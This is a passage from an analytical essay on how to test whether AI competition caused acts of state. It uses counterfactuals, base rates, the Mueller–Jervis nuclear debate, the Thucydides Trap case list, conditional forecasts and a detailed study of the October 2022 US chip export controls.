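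Imagining a narrower change works better. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Suppose that progress had stalled soon afterwards because larger models trained on more data had stopped getting better. The graphics chips, the companies and the quarrels between governments would all still have been there. The reason for the stall matters, because if chips had stopped improving instead, the imagined world would also differ from the real one in the chips that governments were restricting.

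A smaller change is to imagine that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, arrived three years late. They rest on a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 but could plausibly have published in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-3 would then have come out in 2023 instead of 2020, and ChatGPT in late 2025. In 2022 officials would have faced nearly the same chip industry and the same rival, but they would have had only older kinds of AI, such as face recognition, to worry about.

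| Change to history | What it can test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stalls in 2016 | Whether a state would have acted at all in the years that followed | Knock-on changes pile up each year |
| Large language models arrive three years late | When, on what scale and in what form states acted from about 2020 | Other kinds of AI remain, and another team might have closed the gap |
| One model's release slips by six months | The timing of an act that came soon after the release | Shows nothing about AI in general |

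None of these worlds is entirely free of AI, so an analyst should state the result just as narrowly. For example, an analyst who imagines language models arriving three years late might conclude that the rule would have come even with that delay. Others can argue with that conclusion, but it can't support the much larger claim that AI had nothing to do with the rule.

### When another cause would have been enough

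Suppose a town closes its bridge whenever an inspector finds a crack in it or the river floods the road, and one morning both happen. The bridge would still have closed if either one had not happened. By the simplest counterfactual test, neither caused the closure, which is absurd, since something did. This problem is called overdetermination.

Now suppose that the inspector finds the crack on Monday and the flood comes on Wednesday. The crack caused the closure, but without it the town would have closed the bridge two days later because of the flood. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an outcome before a second cause that would also have produced it. If AI is the crack and an old rivalry is the flood, AI determined when the state acted but not whether it did. The difference in timing matters little if the rivalry would have produced the same act within a week, and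 a great deal if it would have taken ten years.

When one trigger for a political decision is absent, another often comes along. Many accounts of the Vietnam War emphasize the Vietcong's 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku, after which the United States escalated. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would arrive soon. Levy therefore asks analysts to look for other events that would have led to the same outcome. A minister who signs a chip rule a week after a rival unveils a powerful AI model may have been waiting for an occasion, and a spy scandal might have served just as well.

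Overdetermination is easy to confuse with a case where AI is only a label, because in both the state would have done the same thing without AI. To tell them apart, an analyst also has to ask what the state would have done with AI but without the older cause.

| What happened | Would the state have acted on the older cause without AI? | Would it have acted on AI without the older cause? |
|---|---|---|
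| AI was only a label | Yes | No |
| Each cause was enough alone | Yes | Yes |
| The state acted only because both were present | No | No |
| AI was enough, and the older cause was not | No | Yes |

The right-hand column is usually harder to fill in. Imagining a United States with no rivalry with China means changing as much history as imagining a democratic Soviet Union. Real cases can help. The American chip controls of October 2022 did not apply to Britain, although DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Evidently, a country's strong AI industry was not enough to make Washington restrict chip sales to it.

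When two causes were each enough to produce an act, neither was necessary. Giving each half the credit would be misleading, because it suggests that removing one would have halved the effect. Neither ending AI competition nor settling the older dispute would reverse the act on its own.

Few causes are certain to be enough on their own, however. Suppose the older rivalry alone had an 80% chance of leading to a rule, AI alone had a 70% chance, and the two worked independently. Together they made a rule 94% likely. Without AI, the chance would have been 80%, so AI raised it by 14 percentage points, even though a rule was already likely.

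### Comparing with those who have no stake in AI

Fearon's other way of adding cases is to find real ones. If AI competition is changing how states behave, states with little stake in it should be changing less. The formal version of this test, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group exposed to a cause with the change over the same years in a group that was not. The invented figures below show new export restrictions per state per year.

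| | 2011–16 | 2017–22 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States competing over AI | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| States with no stake in AI competition | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Gap between the groups | 1 | 3 | +2 |

Two extra restrictions a year is a better estimate of AI's effect than six or three. Competing states imposed six more a year in the later period than before, but four of those probably came from something that affected everyone, such as a general turn away from free trade. The gap between the groups in the later period was three, although a gap of one already existed before.

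This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Fearon argued more generally that comparing real cases supports a causal claim only if the other causes would have stayed the same had the suspected cause been different. An analyst can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but it isn't proven.

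The assumption that restrictions would have grown at the same rate everywhere without AI is doubtful. The states that compete hardest over AI are also the largest, richest and most hostile to one another, and hostility alone could have made their restrictions grow faster. The estimate would then overstate AI's effect. It would understate the effect if states with no stake in AI copied rules from states that have one, or adopted them under pressure from an ally.

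Comparing sectors within one state avoids some of this, because the state's disputes with other states are the same for every sector. If a government tightened its controls on submarine parts and jet engines as sharply as on AI chips, worsening relations would be a good explanation. If it tightened only the controls on chips, the reason would have to be specific to chips. It might be AI, or it might be that the rival had no other supplier.

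### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

The best-known argument of this kind is about nuclear weapons, which people commonly credit for the absence of a world war between the great powers since 1945. Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the peace would probably have held without them.

Mueller gave four reasons. The Second World War had killed some 50 million people, and few who remembered it wanted another. The United States and the Soviet Union had come out of that war dominant in their own regions and broadly content. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over open conquest. Leaders on both sides believed that a small war could easily grow into a ruinous one, whether or not it became nuclear.

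To support the last point, Mueller argued that even a successful Soviet invasion of Western Europe would have led to years of war against an American economy that Moscow could not reach. Soviet leaders knew that economy well, since the United States had sent them 409,526 trucks during the war against Germany. The American lead in atomic weapons had not stopped Stalin from at least acquiescing in North Korea's attack on the South in 1950. Mueller thought the lesson of Korea, where the United States fought hard for a place it had called peripheral, would have restrained Moscow with or without the bomb.

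He concluded that the peace had more than one sufficient cause. A jump from the 50th floor is more frightening than one from the 5th, he wrote, but anyone reasonably satisfied with life will avoid both.

Jervis (1988), in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, replied that the comparison hides three differences. Nuclear war would be far more destructive. Most people in Germany and Japan survived defeat, and many later prospered, which might not be possible after a nuclear war. It would also leave no winner, whereas the Soviet Union could consider the Second World War terrible but worth fighting. And it could be over in hours, so leaders could not count on having time to negotiate once they saw the damage.

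The difference in speed weakens Mueller's case most. Conventional wars can be short, as Germany showed in 1940 and Israel in 1967, and a state that expects a quick victory will not be deterred by the prospect of a slow defeat. For years most American officials believed the Soviet Union could win a conventional war in Europe cheaply. Jervis thought that without nuclear weapons each side would have kept looking for a way to win quickly, and might at some point have believed it had found one.

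Jervis agreed with Mueller that the Soviet Union was basically a satisfied power, that modern societies gain little from war, and that war would be unlikely if both sides were certain it would last for years. They disagreed about whether leaders would have stayed certain of that for four decades without nuclear weapons. The best evidence would be a case in which generals offered a leader a quick conventional victory and the leader refused. It would favour Jervis if the leader refused for fear of nuclear retaliation, and Mueller if the leader simply did not believe the generals.

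*Cold War Statesmen Confront the Bomb*, a collection of studies, looks for roughly this sort of evidence in the careers of ten leaders, including Truman, Stalin and Mao. Almost all its contributors concluded that the bomb had changed how these leaders thought about war, though Mueller dissented in an epilogue. This finding gives Jervis some support, but leaders who feared the bomb had little reason to dwell on the horrors of conventional war, so their silence about those horrors doesn't show that they would have ignored them without the bomb.

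Comparison with earlier periods can't settle the matter. Mueller attributed the peace partly to wealthy societies gradually losing their taste for war, as Holland did in the eighteenth century. Fearon pointed out that neither this change nor nuclear weapons varied much before 1945, so we can't observe one without the other in any earlier period. Mueller also didn't explore a world that had nuclear weapons but not the change in attitudes, and without that scenario we can't rank the two causes.

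Comparison with other countries over the same years is more useful. Mueller noted that, with a few minor exceptions, the 48 wealthiest countries had fought no wars with one another since 1945, though most of them had no nuclear weapons. Many were allies of a nuclear power, so the bomb still influenced them. His figures on civil war are harder to attribute to nuclear weapons. By one count, 43 civil wars began between 1945 and 1980, none of them in the developed world, and nuclear weapons do little to prevent civil wars. Something else was evidently making rich countries more peaceful, although that doesn't prove it would have restrained the two superpowers in a crisis.

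Mueller's imagined world is also hard to keep consistent. The United States disarmed heavily after 1945, and Mueller himself suggested that it might not have done so without the bomb to rely on. Jervis expected larger armies and a sharper conventional arms race in a world without nuclear weapons. Both sides in Europe would then have had more troops, which could have made war less tempting or a surprise attack more frightening.

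Mueller's evidence makes it likely that there would have been no third world war even without nuclear weapons, but it doesn't show that the weapons were irrelevant. He accepted that they were extra insurance against a reckless leader like Hitler or a desperate crisis in Central Europe, though he said that neither had come close to happening. The bomb may therefore have made war between the superpowers considerably less likely from 1945 to 1988, even if they would not have fought without it.

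## How often did states do such things before AI?

Governments restricted exports, subsidised factories and staged military drills before advanced AI existed. Those acts can be counted, whereas any imagined world without AI is open to dispute. The count gives a base rate, which is how often acts of a given kind occur in comparable situations. Statisticians call the set of comparable situations the reference class. If a government tightened its export rules 20 times in the ten years before AI became a major policy issue, those ten years are the reference class and the base rate is two a year.

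Counting earlier cases should come before any question about AI, because the count supplies the prior odds that Bayes's rule needs. The 1:3 odds in the invented chip-rule case were only an assumption.

### Counting the extra acts

A simple formula compares the old rate with the new one:

excess share = (rate now − rate before) / rate now

If a state used to restrict exports twice a year and now does so three times a year, the excess share is (3 − 2)/3, so at most a third of its present restrictions are extra. Those extra restrictions could be due to AI or to anything else that changed in the meantime, such as a trade war.

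This upper limit depends on the older causes staying as strong as they were. If the state's old quarrel with its neighbour had been cooling and would by now have led to only one restriction a year, two of the three restrictions are extra. An analyst who uses the formula should therefore check whether the dispute has eased or worsened.

The formula also can't show which of the three restrictions is the extra one. Without other information, each has at most a one-in-three chance of being it, or prior odds of at most 1:2. Evidence about the particular decision can raise or lower those odds.

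AI can affect what a state does even when the excess share is zero. A state that restricted machine tools twice a year and now restricts AI chips twice a year may have changed its targets because of AI. A change in timing can also raise the excess share for one year when AI has added no restrictions overall. If officials bring one of next year's two restrictions forward, this year's count is three and next year's is one.

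### What chance can do to a small count

Small counts vary a great deal from year to year even when nothing has changed. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the rate is r, the probability of exactly k events in a year is:

P(k) = e^(−r) × r^k / k!

If a state imposes an average of two restrictions a year, the probability is 13.5% for none in a given year, 27.1% for one and 27.1% for two, which leaves about 32% for three or more. A state whose behaviour has not changed will therefore impose three or more restrictions in about one year in three, so one such year is weak evidence that its behaviour has changed.

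A longer run of busy years is better evidence that the rate has risen. The table shows how often the average would be at least three a year by chance if the true rate were two.

| Years counted | Restrictions expected | Restrictions observed | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 8% |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 2% |

These percentages are calculated as if the old rate were known, but it rarely is. Ten restrictions in the five years before AI would be compatible with a true rate of about one to nearly four a year. Acts of state are also not independent. One government's restriction often provokes another's, so restrictions come in bunches and busy years are more common than the Poisson distribution implies.

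Choosing which year to examine after seeing the counts makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect of AI. If states imposed restrictions at a steady average rate of two a year, only about 5% of years would have five or more, but about 42% of decades would contain at least one such year. An analyst who notices that year and looks for an AI advance just before it will nearly always find one.

### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

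The best-known count of this kind concerns war between great powers. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, named the "Thucydides Trap" after the ancient historian who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made war between them inevitable. His project's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, lists 16 rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Xi Jinping raised the idea with President Trump in May 2026 (de Guzman 2026, *Xi Warns Trump of 'Thucydides' Trap'*), and said in Washington that September that the trap could be overcome (Gerui Wang 2026, *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*).

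AI played no part in any of the 16 cases, so they are a reason to expect trouble between the United States and China whatever happened in AI. Even the peaceful cases were tense. After Columbus reached the Americas in 1492, Spain and Portugal came close to war over the new lands, until the pope intervened and they signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. A chip rule is much milder than a war, and rivals quarrel far more often than they go to war. One might conclude that a rising China and a ruling United States had at least a 75% chance of serious friction without AI.

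The way the Belfer Center chose its cases weakens this conclusion. According to its *Resources and Methodology*, the researchers went through standard histories and tried to include every case since 1500 in which historians had identified competition between a major rising power and a major ruling one. They counted as war any conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year. Because a case qualified only if historians had seen competition, every case on the list will show friction, and the list can't be used to estimate how often a rising power and a ruling one got along so well that historians saw no contest.

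Graduate students and faculty at New York University who re-examined the project objected to its use of war as the outcome. They would have measured the quality of relations instead, because war often comes at the end of a long decline. That measure would suit the question about AI much better, since export controls and drills are part of that decline. It would still require a list that included cases in which relations stayed calm.

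*Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (Chan, 2021) names some cases missing from Allison's list in which one country overtook another without war. Germany overtook Russia, Japan overtook Britain, France and Germany, and China has since overtaken all five, at least economically. Adding these nine pairs lowers the share that ended in war from 12 in 16 (75%) to 12 in 25 (48%). A defender of the list could fairly reply that a country with a larger economy doesn't always threaten to displace the one it has passed. Japan, for example, overtook Britain while both were allies of the United States.

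Including other omitted cases would raise the share that ended in war. A 2019 paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that Allison included Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs in the seventeenth century but not Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. The Spanish-American War of 1898 is also missing. With those two added, 14 of 18 cases (78%) ended in war.

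Chan's more basic complaint is that Allison never gave criteria for calling a state "rising" or "ruling". Allison's list treats Britain and France as ruling powers as late as the 1990s. Measures of national power can also give absurd results. One widely used index showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States shortly before the Soviet Union fell apart. Chan considered income per person a better guide to power than size, and by that measure the United States was still more than six times ahead of China in 2019, so the two countries may not count as a ruling and a rising power at all. The Belfer Center concedes that scholars have no agreed measure of national power.

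Sixteen cases would be few even if everyone agreed on them. If they were a random sample from a larger set, 12 wars in 16 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 93%. Hanania noted in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison had acknowledged that his work might not withstand statistical scrutiny.

Critics also doubt that shifts in power caused the wars. Chan wanted Allison to compare these shifts with other causes, such as arms races, old grudges and alliances. In *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?*, Wan (2026) argued that alliances are the more direct cause of such wars. On this view, war between the United States and China has become less likely, other things being equal, because Trump has loosened American alliances and China avoids binding ones. This dispute matters less for judging AI's role, since shifting power, alliances and grudges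 all predate AI.

Allison's count therefore supports a high prior for friction between the United States and China without AI, but not a reliable percentage. It is also far too general to show whether that friction would have included a rule on processors in October 2022. To judge that, an analyst needs a class of acts much more like the rule itself.

### Choosing the class

The same history yields very different base rates for war, depending on which cases an analyst treats as comparable to the present one.

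| Reference class | Cases | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Allison's rivalries | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Only those before 1945 | 14 | 12 | 86% |
| Only those since 1945 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All 16, plus Chan's nine peaceful pairs | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The two rivalries since 1945 are the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany beside Britain and France. Both took place in the nuclear age, which is a good reason to prefer them to the older rivalries, but two cases are hardly enough to estimate a rate. A narrower class usually resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer cases.

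No formula can determine the right reference class, but an analyst can choose one before counting, so that the result doesn't influence the choice, and then try two or three others. If the act was common in all of them, it is fairly safe to conclude that it needed no help from AI. If its frequency differs between classes, the analyst should report a range.

Defining the reference class so that only acts involving AI can belong to it settles the answer in advance. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions a US export-control directive of 12 June 2026 that suspended foreign nationals' access to two AI models made by the American company Anthropic. If the class is "restrictions on access to AI models", the rate before AI is zero and the excess share is 100%, whatever the government's motive. If the class is "restrictions on foreigners'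 access to new technology with military uses", there are decades of examples. Analysts should define the class by features that an act could have had before AI existed, such as who was restricting whom and how advanced the technology was for its time.

### When the past misleads

Base rates are useful only while the conditions that produced them last. A forecaster in 1945 who counted past wars between great powers would have expected another before long, but the United States and the Soviet Union never fought one. Jervis attributed this to nuclear weapons, and Mueller mostly to other causes. If AI changes conditions as much as nuclear weapons may have, counts from before 2017 will also be misleading.

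AI could make conflict either more or less common. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats it as close to certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but calls it "genuinely open" whether this makes war between great powers more likely. That depends on whether AI favours attackers or defenders, whether states are racing or just modernising their forces as usual, and whether a race would end in war or in stable deterrence.

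A real break with the past would appear in the counts as a lasting change in level. Suppose a state restricted exports about twice a year from 2005 to 2022 and about six times a year since. At the old rate, chance would produce six or more restrictions in fewer than 2% of years, so several such years in a row would rule out chance as the explanation. An older trend can also look like a break. If restrictions had averaged two a year, then three, then four over successive five-year periods, five a year in the next period would just continue the trend. The excess share would be 40% if measured against the average of the earlier periods, but zero if measured against the trend.

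The date of the break also matters, because it may match an older cause. A jump in 2018 fits the start of the US–China trade war as well as it fits China's 2017 AI plan. A jump in 2023 fits the release of ChatGPT, but also the aftermath of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A lasting rise whose date matches no older cause would be strong evidence for AI. Similar rises in several countries, each beginning when that country's government took up AI, would be stronger evidence, since one outside shock would be unlikely to reach them all on such different dates.

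### Does knowing about AI help to predict what states do?

If AI drives a kind of act, people who know how AI is progressing should be better at forecasting such acts. A simple test would give two groups of forecasters the same questions about export controls and military drills, but brief only one group regularly on AI. If the briefed group's forecasts are no more accurate, AI probably has little to do with whether and when such acts occur. Testing whether AI shapes their form would require questions about form, such as whether the next export rule will cover AI chips.

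An easier version uses conditional forecasts, in which people estimate how likely an event is if something else happens and if it doesn't. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 10% if China disavows force and 41% if it does not. That question had only 19 forecasters, and its condition is part of the older dispute. Testing the effect of AI would require a condition such as rapid AI progress by 2030.

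A gap between the two estimates would not prove that AI was the cause, because AI progress and the chance of conflict might both depend on something else, such as open trade. The forecasters' estimates may also be wrong.

Researchers have run this kind of test on other dangers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about human-caused epidemics. Their median estimate of the yearly risk was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain levels of ability. In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel to compare slow and rapid progress in AI. The median expert forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 would be $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. That round did not ask about chip controls, drills or war, though an earlier one covered security and geopolitics.

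Forecasts that compare the chances of particular acts of state with and without AI progress are much harder to find. Several from 2025 and 2026 come close:

- Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, reported a survey that drew 362 responses between April and June 2026. It asked how a US–China conflict would affect AI, which is the reverse of the test. Respondents did think that the risks of military AI make conflict between great powers more likely.
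- The questionnaire behind it, CFR's *AI Global Order Survey*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, also asked respondents to rank four AI futures by how stable the world would be in each. A ranking gives an order but not the size of the differences.
- The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* included new US controls on AI chips and a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but with no condition about AI attached to either.

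In late 2024, Metaculus had an even closer question, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, to which 37 forecasters gave a probability of 10%. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI about as capable as people at most tasks. There was no matching forecast for five years without AGI, so nobody can tell whether those forecasters thought AGI made a world war more or less likely.

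Forecasters who assume that AI is the cause of a state's action may not think to ask how likely that action would be without AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, observed that most AI forecasts assume a conflict with China would be largely about AI, and argued that one could well come sooner for other reasons. It cited odds from the prediction market Manifold of about 22% for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, for any reason, including AI.

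In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, found that its technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, had largely held up, while most of its political and geopolitical ones had not. This is informal evidence that foreseeing the course of AI doesn't make it easy to foresee what governments will do. But it is only one forecast, and Kokotajlo may have misjudged how AI would affect governments rather than whether it would.

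A proper test is now easier to run. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reported that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but listed conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Human experts could also commit to predictions in advance. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study of how well experts predict distant events, proposed that rival schools of thought agree on reputational bets. Analysts who attribute a country's chip rules to AI and analysts who attribute them to an older rivalry could each forecast the next five years of rules, and publish their forecasts before any of those rules appear.

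## Were the US chip controls of October 2022 driven by AI?

The officials behind the US chip controls of 7 October 2022 left an unusually full record. BIS published more than 100 pages of rules and the reasons for them, its head answered questions in public three weeks later, and several White House staff have since described how the policy came about.

### What the rules did

The rules limited China's purchases of fast processors, goods for supercomputers, and tools for making advanced chips. The thresholds below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

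| What the rules restricted | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Processors | A connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second, and a processing score of at least 4,800 |
| Goods for a supercomputer | At least 100 million billion calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, or twice that on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet |
| Tools and other goods for factories making logic chips | 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or any design with non-flat transistors |
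| The same for factories making DRAM memory | 18 nanometres or finer |
| The same for factories making NAND flash memory | 128 layers or more |

A chip's processing score is the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Logic chips do calculations, DRAM holds the data a computer is currently using, and NAND flash provides long-term storage. Smaller nanometre figures mean newer manufacturing methods.

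Sellers needed a licence for anything past these limits. BIS would normally refuse one, but said it would judge applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies. The rules also covered chips that foreign companies made with American tools or software, so a factory in Taiwan could not make the restricted processors for a Chinese customer. American engineers needed a licence to give any help to China's most advanced chip factories.

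### Earlier controls

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a joint body called CoCom to try to keep advanced military technology from the Soviet bloc (*Hard Then, Harder Now*, 2025). A former BIS official interviewed in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022) said that these controls had a broad strategic purpose, whereas the international lists that followed from 1996 covered goods tied to particular weapons and singled out no country.

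The United States restricted sales of fast computers to China before modern AI existed. In the 1990s it required licences to sell Chinese buyers computers above a certain speed, because such machines could simulate nuclear explosions, and it raised the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers improved.

From 2015 American officials acted against one Chinese organisation after another.

| Date | Measure | Main concern |
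|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | BIS restricts sales to four supercomputing organisations, ending Intel's direct sales of processors to them | Nuclear weapons research |
| May 2019 | BIS restricts sales to Huawei, the telecoms company | Alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran, and the security of phone networks |
| June 2019 | BIS restricts five more organisations working on supercomputers | Military uses |
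| 2019 | Under American pressure, the Dutch government withholds a licence for ASML to ship its most advanced chipmaking machine to China | Advanced chips reaching China's military |
| October 2019 | BIS restricts SenseTime, Megvii and other AI and surveillance companies | Repression of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
| May 2020 | BIS stops foreign factories from using American tools to make Huawei's chips | Huawei's phone networks |
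| December 2020 | BIS restricts SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips | Ties to China's military |
| April 2021 | BIS restricts seven more supercomputing organisations, including the chip designer Phytium | Hypersonic missiles and other weapons |

BIS took six of these steps in the two years from May 2019. At that rate, the chance of no further step in the eighteen months to October 2022 would have been a few per cent. This estimate is rough because such steps come in bunches and all six followed China's 2017 AI plan, although AI competition was not the main concern in any of them.

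Officials also had a reason, unconnected with AI, to stop restricting exports company by company. China's government has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research and industry to the armed forces. BIS argued in 2022 that the policy made it harder to tell which goods would end up in weapons. Gregory Allen wrote for CSIS that after the 2015 refusal, China's National University of Defense Technology kept building supercomputers with the banned Intel processors, which it obtained through shell companies. Allen concluded that the Biden administration had stopped trying to separate military buyers from civilian ones. Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, still held this view in 2026, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that China's military and civilian realms have no meaningful separation.

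### Three explanations

Officials in 2022 were worried about Chinese AI, Chinese weapons and Chinese industry at the same time, so the hypotheses have to concern which worry carried the most weight:

- AI competition: officials acted mainly to keep China behind in AI, and would have wanted much less if AI progress had stalled in 2016.
- Military modernisation: officials acted mainly to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons and weapons laboratories, and would have wanted much the same rules if AI had stalled.
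- Holding back industry: officials acted mainly to keep Chinese chipmaking behind, whatever the chips were for.

Allen made the best-known case that competition over AI drove the controls. He argued that the administration was trying to "strangle" China's AI industry by cutting off AI chips, the software for designing them, the tools for making them and the parts for building those tools. He also took the rules as a sign that the administration believed the hype about AI. BIS itself made the case that military modernisation was the motive. Sheehan (2022) stressed industry, arguing in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" Chinese chip manufacturing.

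The three hypotheses lead to different expectations about what the rules would contain.

| Part of the rules | If AI was the main concern | If weapons were | If industry was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor limits that match AI chips | Expected | Somewhat surprising | Possible |
| A supercomputer limit in 64-bit arithmetic | Somewhat surprising | Expected | Possible |
| Limits on tools for advanced logic chips | Expected | Expected | Expected |
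| Limits on tools for flash memory | Surprising | Possible | Expected |
| No limits on tools for older chips | Expected | Somewhat surprising | Surprising |

### What officials said at the time

BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and watch its own citizens. It noted that China intended to lead the world in AI by 2030. It also cited an American intelligence estimate that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. The mention of AI is only weak evidence that AI drove the controls, since any official restricting fast processors in 2022 would probably have mentioned it.

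The emphasis on weapons is also weak evidence, because the law encouraged it. A 2018 statute lets BIS control Americans' activities connected with nuclear weapons, missiles and a short list of similar matters. BIS therefore had to link advanced chips to such weapons before it could stop American engineers from servicing Chinese chip factories. It would have written the passages about weapons whichever of the three concerns mattered most.

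Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, explained the controls in military terms in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Asked about the effect on China's economy, he listed sensors, radar, missile seekers and precision-guided weapons before mentioning autonomous vehicles and AI. He had spent decades at the Pentagon, including years buying weapons, and might have put weapons first whatever the White House's reasons were. He also denied wanting to destroy China's economy, but an official who did want to would have said the same.

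The speech that most commentators quote came three weeks before the rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies* (2022), Sullivan said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, such as advanced logic and memory chips. The law firm Covington's note to clients, *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), presented the October rules as the result of this new approach, which it called "technology containment".

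The speech is evidence that weapons were not the main concern. An official worried only about weapons could have kept refusing particular goods to particular users, and wouldn't have needed the largest possible lead in memory chips. Still, the break with past policy was smaller than it sounds. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) pointed out that earlier policy had already blocked some exports to protect an American lead in commercial technology with possible military uses.

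It is harder to tell from the speech whether Sullivan's main concern was AI or industry. Sullivan listed AI as one of three computing technologies, with microelectronics and quantum computing, and computing as one of three priorities, with biotechnology and clean energy. The audience was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the work of the AI commission he chaired. That audience would have welcomed hearing that the chip controls were about AI, but Sullivan didn't say so, which is mild evidence that AI was not the whole reason. Sullivan did say that the controls on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could wear down an enemy's forces over time.

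### The processor limits

The strongest evidence that AI drove the controls is in the processor limits, which applied only to chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Allen observed that this exempted the processors in game consoles, which work alone, and covered those that companies link together in data centres to train and run large AI models. However, laboratories that simulate nuclear explosions also link processors in large numbers, so the limit on connection speed is consistent with a concern about weapons as well as AI.

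The way the controls scored chips better separates the AI explanation from the warhead one. Simulating an explosion generally takes precise 64-bit numbers, while AI models can train on 16-bit numbers. In 2022 the standard chip for training large models was Nvidia's A100. By Nvidia's figures it did 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a score of 4,992, which was just over the limit. Its connections carried 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit. On 64-bit numbers it did about 9.7 trillion operations a second, a score of about 620, or roughly an eighth of the limit. Officials worried mainly about warheads would more naturally have measured 64-bit speed, as older American controls on computers did.

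BIS also explained how to count the operations of "artificial neurons" and of other units with "modifiable weights", the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns in training. Someone drafting a rule aimed at weapons laboratories would have had little reason to explain this. Together, these details are close to conclusive evidence that AI shaped the processor limits. They are much weaker evidence that there would have been no rules without AI, because officials who had already decided to act against China could have picked AI chips as the target that would hurt it most.

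The limit on supercomputers seems to reflect an older worry about weapons. It was set at 100 million billion 64-bit calculations per second, just below the top speed of Tianhe-2A, the improved version of a machine involved in the 2015 refusal. (Since 100 is a round number, this may be a coincidence.) BIS also tightened its restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that it had listed between 2015 and 2021. Seven were national supercomputing centres, but the list also included SenseTime, Megvii and other AI companies, so even this part of the rules was not purely about weapons.

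### Tools and memory chips

The limits on chipmaking tools affected far more than AI. They covered 14-nanometre and finer methods, which factories also use to make processors for phones and laptops. The flash-memory limit threatened YMTC, a Chinese company whose chips Apple had been considering for iPhones sold in China. AI data centres need flash memory, but so does nearly every other modern computer, and a shortage of it was not holding Chinese AI back.

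If AI had been the only reason for the rules, they should not have covered flash memory, but they did, so that version of the AI hypothesis fails a hoop test. The version in which AI was the main reason survives, because people who cared about AI also wanted limits on chipmaking tools. Without those limits, China could have replaced the forbidden processors with its own. The AI commission had recommended tighter controls on these tools in 2021, so limits on tools for logic chips are about equally likely under all three hypotheses and don't help to choose between them.

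The flash memory rules also fit poorly with the weapons hypothesis. They stopped Chinese factories from getting the tools to make advanced flash memory but still let Chinese buyers import the finished chips, which would have made little sense if officials feared the chips would go into missiles. BIS replied that the danger lay in China's ability to make such chips at home. That is a reasonable military argument, since a war would cut off imports, but officials who wanted to hold back Chinese chipmaking for its own sake could be expected to make it too.

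The main evidence against the industry hypothesis is that the rules left out older chips. Estevez said that China could go on making chips of 28 nanometres and above, the kind found in washing machines and airbags. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, an interview he gave after leaving office, Sullivan recalled that a respected figure in the technology field had wanted to control these chips too. Sullivan gave three reasons for a narrower policy: the risk of Chinese retaliation, the need to keep the support of allies and companies, and the wish to restrict only technology with real military or strategic importance.

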